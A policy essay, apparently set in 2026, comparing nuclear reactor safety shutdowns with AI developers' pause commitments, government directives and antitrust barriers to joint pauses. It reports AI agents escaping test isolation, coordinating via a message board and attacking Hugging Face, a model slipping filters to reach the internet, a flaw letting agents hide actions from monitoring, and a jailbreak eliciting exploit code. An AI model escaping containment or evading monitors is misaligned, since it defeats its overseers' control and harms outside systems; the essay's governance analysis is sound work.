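The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal company that supplies electricity in the American South, had a history of fighting regulators. When courts ruled that its Tellico Dam violated environmental law, TVA eventually got an exemption from Congress, as Konisky and Teodoro recount. Yet in 1985 it shut down all its operating reactors.

TVA had three reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama and two at Sequoyah in Tennessee. One at Browns Ferry was already closed for refuelling, and TVA shut the other two in March after a series of equipment and management problems. In August it shut both reactors at Sequoyah because it could not prove that their electrical equipment would keep working in the heat and steam of an accident. Nobody had been hurt, and the equipment might have worked.

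TVA made the decision itself, but under pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent federal agency that could have fined it, ordered the reactors to close or suspended their licences. The commission had been criticising TVA's management for some time, and TVA had only months left to prove that the equipment was sound. In September 1985 the commission demanded that TVA explain, before restarting any reactor, how it would correct its problems. From then on, TVA could not reopen a reactor without satisfying the commission.

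The halt lasted far longer than planned. Sequoyah restarted in 1988, and the second and third reactors at Browns Ferry in 1991 and 1995. The first Browns Ferry reactor stayed closed until 2007, and restarting it cost about $1.8 billion. TVA also had a nearly complete reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee, which did not start up until 1996. The Watts Bar delay is the closest of these examples to a training pause, because it kept a new and expensive project from starting up.

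TVA's customers paid most of the bill. Since 1959, its power business has had to cover its own costs from electricity sales and borrowing. The local utilities that bought its power had long contracts and could not easily leave. Lenders also continued to treat TVA as very safe. By law, the federal government does not guarantee TVA's bonds, but investors have long assumed that it would not let the company default. This implicit guarantee probably made a long closure easier to finance.

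TVA could also manage without the reactors. It had coal plants and dams, and demand for electricity had grown so much less than it expected that it had recently cancelled eight unfinished reactors.

### EDF's cracked pipes

France could much less easily do without its nuclear reactors, which normally supply about 70% of its electricity. In late 2021, EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, found cracks during a routine inspection of its Civaux plant. The cracks were in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water into the reactor after an accident. EDF shut down three other reactors of the same design as a precaution, found more cracks, and extended its checks. By mid-2022 it had taken 12 of its 56 reactors offline because of known or suspected cracking. Others were shut down for ordinary maintenance, so at one point more than half the fleet was out of service.

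EDF made the first decisions to close reactors itself, but the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, is independent of the government and could have ordered the closures. EDF had reason to take that power seriously, because in 2017 ASN had made it shut all four reactors at Tricastin until the company strengthened a canal embankment that might have failed in an earthquake. In 2022 ASN reviewed EDF's inspection programme and repair plans.

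During the closures, electricity was scarce and extremely expensive because Russia had invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies to Europe. EDF's nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, the lowest in more than 30 years, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over four decades. Ministers pressed EDF to restart its reactors by winter. Unlike Airbus in 2025, EDF had no quick fix. It had to cut out and replace sections of pipe, and some reactors stayed closed for more than a year.

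EDF lost €17.9 billion in 2022, partly because of the cracks. A backlog of maintenance had also reduced output, and the government had made EDF sell extra electricity cheaply to protect consumers from high prices. The state, which already held about 84% of the company, put in new capital and then spent about €9.7 billion buying out the other shareholders. The buyout money went to those shareholders and was not a direct payment for the pause, but the purchase removed any doubt that the state would bear the remaining losses.

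A private company of the same size might not have survived such a year without help. This is good evidence that state backing can make a safety halt affordable. The government also accepted the halt when it most needed the output, although ministers plainly wanted the halt to be short.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power runs all of South Korea's reactors and belongs to a state-controlled electricity company, KEPCO. In February 2012 its oldest reactor, Kori 1, lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance, and a backup generator failed to start. A reactor needs power for cooling even when it is off. The plant's managers hid the failure and later restarted the reactor. The regulator learned of the failure about a month later, after a local councillor heard about it and began asking questions. The regulator then ordered a shutdown, and Kori 1 stayed offline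 until the summer.

A larger scandal followed in November, when the government announced that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts delivered over the previous decade. Most were in two reactors at Yeonggwang, which closed for about two months while workers replaced the parts. In May 2013, after an anonymous tip, the regulator found that someone had faked test results for control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment in an accident. It ordered two working reactors to stop and kept a third, already closed for maintenance, from restarting. All three restarted in January 2014.

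The operator did not forge most of these papers, but it failed to check what it bought. Some of its own staff were also corrupt. By October 2013 prosecutors had charged about 100 people, including a former head of the company.

The halt led to a summer of power shortages in South Korea, and the government restricted air conditioning in public buildings. Replacing the lost nuclear power with more expensive gas cost KEPCO and its customers a great deal. The regulator did not relent when exports were at stake either. Cables at Shin Kori 3, an unfinished reactor, failed new tests and had to be replaced, even though South Korea was using the reactor to demonstrate the design it had sold to the United Arab Emirates.

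The forgeries began long before South Korea had an independent regulator. Until October 2011, the science ministry, which also promoted nuclear research, was responsible for nuclear safety. A new commission then took over, and the main scandals emerged within two years. Informants deserve much of the credit for exposing them, since the commission's inspectors had not found the problems on their own.

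### Why some companies stopped

All three companies faced a regulator that could close their reactors. TVA and EDF expected the regulator to do so if they kept operating, so they gave up little by stopping first. The Korean managers hoped the regulator would never find out. A regulator's power therefore deters a company only when the company is likely to fail at hiding the problem. The Chinese evidence is similar, since connected companies suffered after an accident but could avoid inspections before one.

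EDF's fault was also easy to measure. Engineers could find a crack with ultrasound, estimate its depth and calculate whether the pipe would hold. ASN could check the calculation, so a minister who wanted the reactor restarted had little basis for objecting. In South Korea, everyone relied on certificates instead of measurements until someone tested the cables again. TVA's case falls between the two. It could not show that its equipment was safe, and under the rules that was a reason to stop.

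No foreign rival stood to gain much from any of these halts. TVA's customers could not switch to another supplier. France bought power from its neighbours, but Germany did not gain a lasting advantage by selling it. South Korea risked its reputation as an exporter, which is probably the closest any of these cases came to competitive pressure from abroad.

Finally, somebody other than the managers could cover the losses. The French state used its own money, while TVA and the Korean company relied heavily on customers who could not switch suppliers. This support matters only once a company or its regulator has decided to stop. It does not guarantee a halt, because the Korean managers had the same support when they hid the blackout.

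Three cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. They also give too favourable a picture, because a state company that successfully hides a fault never appears in the record. All three come from nuclear power, which most countries regulate more strictly than almost any other industry.

### Which of these conditions does AI have?

| Condition | TVA | EDF | Korean operator | Leading American AI developers |
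|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator able to order a halt | Yes | Yes | Yes, from late 2011 | Not for training |
| Fault that outsiders can measure | Partly | Yes | Only by repeating the tests | Partly |
| No foreign rival that gains from a halt | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Someone else willing to cover the cost | Customers | The state | Parent company and customers | No public promise |

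No American agency licenses AI training the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The government can still intervene when it wants to, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. But the same administration also wants American developers to stay ahead, so its position resembles that of the Chinese provinces that both managed and inspected their mines. A developer has less reason to stop early if it thinks the government would prefer it to continue.

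AI developers can test for some dangers, such as whether a model can break into a computer system or escape from a test environment. They cannot yet turn the results into a reliable probability of disaster, the way an engineer can estimate whether a cracked pipe will burst. A government that wanted training to continue could find an expert to say the danger was exaggerated. TVA's experience supports OpenAI's suggestion that a training run should not continue without safety documentation. Experts would still argue about how much proof is enough, but the developer would have to wait while they did.

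Funding is probably the easiest condition to meet. The richest developers could pay for a long training pause themselves, and a government could fund one for the rest at a cost that seems manageable compared with France's losses on EDF.

EDF's lack of a foreign rival is much harder to reproduce. Its reactors could produce as much electricity after the shutdown as before, so France lost only the output from the months they were offline. An AI developer that stopped for a year might never recover its lead over foreign rivals.

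## Have AI developers kept their promises to stop?

Without a regulator like the one that oversees American reactors, a training pause depends largely on developers' own promises, and the record of those promises is short. By December 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop unilaterally. OpenAI had halted some of its most advanced training twice, for two weeks and then for 11 days. The heads of four leading developers had called for slower progress without promising to stop training.

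### What the policies commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' safety policies in December 2025, looking for two thresholds in each. The first is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test. The second is a measurable level of protection that the developer must reach once a model shows that sign. The policy should also commit the developer in advance to pausing development or deployment if it cannot reach that level, until it can.

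Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have scored much higher by adopting their competitors' practices.

The assessors found the policies vague about when to pause and unclear about who would make the final decision or could veto it. Eight of the twelve policies mentioned no executive responsible for overseeing risk, and seven gave internal auditors no role. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did name the decision-makers. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject its advice, so the people who decide whether to stop are also responsible for the company's growth.

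These scores measure only what companies have written, and a company may stop despite a vague policy or rewrite a precise one. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had already weakened their commitments without a clear justification. California's law may encourage this. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published policy, so a developer that expects to break a promise has a reason to delete it first.

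### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, later dropped its most important commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required. Except in extreme emergencies, the promise applied whether or not other developers stopped too.

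By June 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company said it was responding to a regulatory climate that now emphasised national competitiveness over precaution. If that is the real reason, the US government influenced the decision without owning shares in Anthropic or forbidding a pause. The company could see that the government wanted American developers to win and was unlikely to make Anthropic's rivals stop too.

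The explanation is partly convincing. In 2023 Anthropic could hope that governments would soon impose similar rules on everyone, so that stopping would barely set it back against rivals. Once that hope faded, a halt by Anthropic alone would have let companies that it might consider less careful take the lead. But a promise to stop alone is only needed when rivals are free to continue. In what is very close to a textbook case of time inconsistency, Anthropic probably gained trust from regulators and recruits while the promise demanded little of it, then dropped the promise as keeping it became likely to do more damage to its competitive position.

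Anthropic did at least change its policy instead of leaving in place a promise it no longer meant to honour. Still, nobody who had relied on the old wording could hold the company to it, because Anthropic had no equivalent of the third party with whom the house buyer in Schelling's example made an enforceable bet.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said it would now consider a pause meaningful only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped (quoted in Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). It argued that a pause by a single developer would change who led the field without giving the world time to deliberate. It also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that cheated could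 take the lead.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) later described this position as a call for a global pause, but Anthropic had asked only for the option of one. Goldstein, who writes on technology and international security, points out that the word "China" never appears in the company's analysis, although a global pause would be impossible without Beijing. He also thinks enforcing a pause would require monitoring the whole AI chip supply chain.

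A promise with these conditions is easy to keep, because the developer doesn't have to do anything until other developers have met them. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to stop, all five would agree only about a third of the time, and the verification would still have to work. In practice developers watch each other, so one large company's agreement might persuade the rest to agree. Nobody can infer from Anthropic's position what the company would do if one of its models proved dangerous and a single important rival refused to stop.

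In August, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. It may have halted some work anyway. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training after its models escaped from test environments run with outside partners. The evidence for this pause is a single report, and a company is most likely to call a training run non-essential when it can easily spare it.

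### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

This reasoning makes sense for some dangers. If a rival's public model already helps criminals break into computers, they may gain little from a second model with the same skills, so withholding it prevents little harm. The reasoning fails for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a second escape would do further damage, and a rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's training runs safer.

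Such clauses can also spread one company's carelessness to the others. Suppose developer A releases a dangerous model without an expensive safeguard. Developer B then drops the same safeguard, and developer C cites both of them to justify doing the same. B and C have kept their written promises, but none of the three companies now uses the safeguard.

Under a policy like this, a government that wanted its national champion to keep going would only have to persuade the company that a foreign rival was being careless. The evidence could be secret, so the company might have no way to check it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The revised version would be considerably more credible if it allowed such adjustments for releases but not for training.

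### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI had never paused development on safety grounds before the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In July, OpenAI ran an internal test of hacking skills on about 1,200 of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). Although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, they set up a message board and broke out to the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

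OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have "Critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold to work on safeguards. It announced a two-week pause on 18 August and a second pause on 25 September.

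| | Pause announced in August | Pause announced in September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | A research model reached the internet from a closed environment |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment; the largest planned run was also on hold | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
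| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | ChatGPT and other public products |
| Length | Two weeks, with no date given for the largest run | 20 September to 1 October |
| Condition for restarting | OpenAI's own security work; for the largest run, also more evidence of alignment | OpenAI's own checks of its fixes and further simulated attacks |
| Outside confirmation of the halt | None reported | None reported |

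OpenAI partly kept its August promise. To its credit, it acted on preliminary evidence about Astra instead of waiting for certainty. But it did not stop all development of the model. OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and evaluations continued because they already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. Continuing some jobs is defensible if a pause is meant to get safeguards in place, but OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided which jobs met them.

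The September pause was broader. A research model working on a question found a gap in the filters around its training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

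A month earlier, OpenAI had said that after a highest-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert belonged in that category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The escape did little harm, but it is a rare chance to compare a written halt rule with what a developer did. A new central system may have solved this particular problem. In November, OpenAI reported that the system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

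OpenAI also decided not to resume the run that had escaped. It planned a new one with more alignment training. I think this is better evidence of good faith than the pause itself, because the company gave up work it had already paid for. How much better depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI did not give.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its new offline environments. The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three days earlier, in its proposal to require safety documentation for such runs, it had called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it presumably relied on something less complete when it decided to restart.

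Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked either the halt or the restart. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

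Outsiders depended on OpenAI to tell them when it had stopped and restarted training. OpenAI announced the September pause five days after it began, and reported the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. A rival that had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have stopped late and might have stayed paused for three weeks too long.

### Calls to slow down together

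Many people inside these companies want a pause that does not depend on one developer's willingness to fall behind. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement had 1,171 signatures in July and 1,293 by mid-September.

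Signing did not commit anyone to stopping. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, outsiders should doubt any company's promise to stop alone, whatever its policy contains. But managers who restarted a dangerous run too early might face objections from some of their most senior staff.

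Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that he had changed his mind about the pace of development because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to improve alignment.

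Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was not a promise to pause. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, a company that had reached the limit would have to stop.

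Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, immediately and alone if necessary. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Perez records a specific commitment from only one of them, Sam Altman, who promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

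The second step may be illegal without the government's help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledged this, and TechSpot reports that Altman's support for the essay had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The state could therefore obstruct a joint pause by leaving the law as it is.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead and about to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. A leader does gain if its rivals stop trying to catch up, but Amodei had already asked for outside control in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, citing the Federal Aviation Administration as the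 example. That power would apply to deployment, so a developer could obey an order and continue training.

OpenAI kept its promise about evaluators fairly quickly. About nine weeks after the essay, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Evaluators with this kind of access might be able to confirm that a training run had stopped, which nobody outside OpenAI seems to have done in September.

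Such evaluators are less independent than the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei compares them. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas OpenAI chose its assessors for a pilot program and could presumably choose others later. Judge O'Connor raised a similar objection when prosecutors let Boeing pick its own compliance consultant. Evaluators can still expose a broken promise if the company lets them publish their findings.

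### What a pause of days reveals about a pause of months

Only one of the events that led OpenAI to stop, Astra's possible "Critical" rating, matched a threshold the company had set in advance for pausing development. OpenAI did not expect the two escapes and probably deserves credit for stopping after them, but a rival or regulator could not have predicted from OpenAI's framework how much it would halt or for how long.

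OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, the Senate was investigating, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Training in an insecure environment could have brought more attacks and more legal trouble. The company spent much of the pause on repairs it needed anyway, and it kept its products on sale. Stopping would be harder for a developer whose model behaves well enough to be profitable but cannot be shown to be safe.

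Outsiders can learn little from a short pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they believe there is a 30% chance that a developer would stop for a year if necessary, a 50% chance that it would stop for a few weeks at most, and a 20% chance that it would never stop. If the developer then pauses for two weeks, they can rule out only the last possibility, and the chance that it would stop for a year rises to 30/80, or 37.5%. They would learn nothing more from a second two-week pause, because a developer willing to stop for only a few weeks would make that one too. They would learn far more from a three-month pause, because only a developer willing to stop for a year would make it.

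A developer that pauses for long enough can also lose its lead. A developer three months ahead of its closest rival can stop for two weeks and keep most of that lead. If it stops for six months while the rival continues at the same speed, it ends up three months behind, and it may fall further behind if the rival can use its newer models to speed up its own research. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was too short to force it to choose between safety and its position in the race.

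Short pauses could, however, make longer ones easier. OpenAI now has a tested way to shut down a job, experience of restarting, and staff who have seen the company stop its most important work. According to Qianlong, it has also not ruled out further temporary pauses as its models become more capable. Schelling's advice to divide a large commitment into small ones would apply if each pause were a somewhat greater sacrifice than the last. Of the two pauses so far, the second was broader but slightly shorter.

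The American government also had little reason to object to either pause. Both ended before a foreign rival could gain much ground, and neither took away a product that officials were using. A six-month halt could let a rival gain that ground and could deprive officials of a product they use.

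## Would a government let its leading AI developer stop?

A developer that wanted to halt training for six months would need its government to at least tolerate it. In 2026 the US government restricted one leading developer's best models and asked another to delay a release, but it also dismissed the industry's call to slow down and punished a developer that limited military use of its models. China has a longer record of stopping its most successful technology companies, though not because of dangerous AI.

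### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

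The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

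Anthropic complied but objected. It tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all could produce the same exploit code. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directive was proportionate. But the government acted quickly, restricting Anthropic's leading product three days after its release and before any publicly known harm. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash.

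The government restored access in stages, letting a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

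Fable 5's restart depended on evidence, which is unusual. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when the system could resume. Even in Fable 5's case, the government did not set the conditions for its return in advance, and it has never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Such a power is too unpredictable for a developer to plan around or a foreign rival to rely on.

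According to Anthropic, the directive covered access to two finished models, not the training of the next one. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, so the directive affected some use inside the company.

### OpenAI's delayed release

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials were concerned because the model's capabilities resembled those of Mythos.

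OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout and began a limited preview on 26 June. Customers first needed government clearance, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and judged the model to be below its own "Critical" threshold for hacking. The restriction lasted 13 days, until the broad release on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

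Officials described the delay as voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to let agencies test powerful models before release, but it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Yet Quartz (2026) pointed out that a list of approved customers went beyond the voluntary testing in the order.

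OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic directive. Still, it started the preview two weeks after a competitor had lost its two best models to a government order, and that would make any government request hard to refuse. A government with this much informal influence could also use it to discourage a pause. It might privately tell a developer that delaying its next model would put contracts or permits at risk, and outsiders might never find out.

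The request, like the June directive, concerned a release. OpenAI could keep training more capable models throughout the 13 days, so neither case is much evidence of how the government would respond to a long training pause.

### The reply to the September call for a slowdown

The government's response to Dario Amodei's September essay is more informative because the essay concerned the pace of development. Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days. He called fears about AI "a hoax" and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

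David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, wrote that he would support a company's decision to slow down if unreleased models were frightening enough. He told companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The companies also wanted the government to give them a waiver from antitrust law and to replace product liability with a system of official approval. Sacks opposed both, and said the waiver would let them "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

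Sacks's statement is the clearest sign that the US government might accept a pause by one company. As an adviser, he could not bind the president, but OpenAI halted its most capable training a week later and no official appears to have objected. However, a pause by one company is the kind developers are least willing to make. Anthropic, for example, had already withdrawn its promise to stop alone.

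Sacks also argued that developers already have a reason to be careful, because they could face enormous claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The White House weakened that argument in November by pushing to limit such liability, because lawsuits can take the place of regulation only if developers still face the threat of them.

A desire to preserve America's lead could explain the government's seemingly inconsistent behaviour in June and September. In June, officials feared that foreigners would get hold of an American model's hacking skills. In September, Trump feared that China would overtake the United States. A government concerned mainly with its lead would restrict a dangerous release and resist a training pause. Different officials may instead have been improvising. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that the White House,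 intelligence agencies, cloud companies and developers made up the process for Fable 5 as they went along. If so, the response to the next request could depend on who receives it.

### Why competition law matters to a joint pause

Developers that will not stop alone could agree to stop together, but American antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal regardless of their purpose, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause would look like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

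A safety justification might not help. An engineers' association that had banned its members from competitive bidding argued that bidding on price would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

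The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves. The table summarises Felstead's analysis and adds a judgement of how much each arrangement would reassure a rival.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk | Assurance for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low | Weak |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Intermediate | Moderate |
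| Developers sign an agreement with each other | High | Strong, if they can verify it |
| A law orders all of them to stop | Very low | Strong, if the government enforces it |

The private agreements to pause that would be most convincing also carry the most legal risk. Written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would persuade each developer that the others had stopped, but they would also give a plaintiff proof of the agreement and a record of its terms.

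On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

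The plaintiffs are far from certain to win. Endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to limit output, and Anthropic had committed only to admitting outside evaluators. But Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. They are seeking triple damages, so even a weak case could make executives more careful about what they say to each other.

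The administration has shown little interest in helping. Speaking personally, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

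The suspicion is reasonable. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that suppressed competition. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. A developer can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. But Just Security warns that an answer often takes months, which may be too slow when a dangerous model is already in training.

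In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work under antitrust law than the debate about a waiver implies. He may well be right about shared tests or research, but a joint halt is a harder case because its purpose is to reduce output.

If the government withheld guidance, the companies would be left to face the courts, and the president has considerable control over whether guidance is issued. A Supreme Court decision left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Even favourable guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead writes that the problem would largely disappear if Congress ordered developers to stop at a specified level of capability, because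 obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

### Could the government make a developer continue?

The best evidence on government compulsion comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified government work but ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that it permit every lawful use and gave it until the 27th to agree.

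Hegseth threatened to shut Anthropic out of military work by labeling it a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make the company supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

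Anthropic refused the demand. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth applied the label but did not invoke the Act. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

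These preliminary rulings decided whether the punishment could stand until a final decision. They gave Anthropic partial protection within weeks, which is fast for a court, but that is a long time when customers are deciding whether to leave. The government still wanted the technology. By June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. The Air Force had similarly kept Boeing for the one launch that nobody else could provide.

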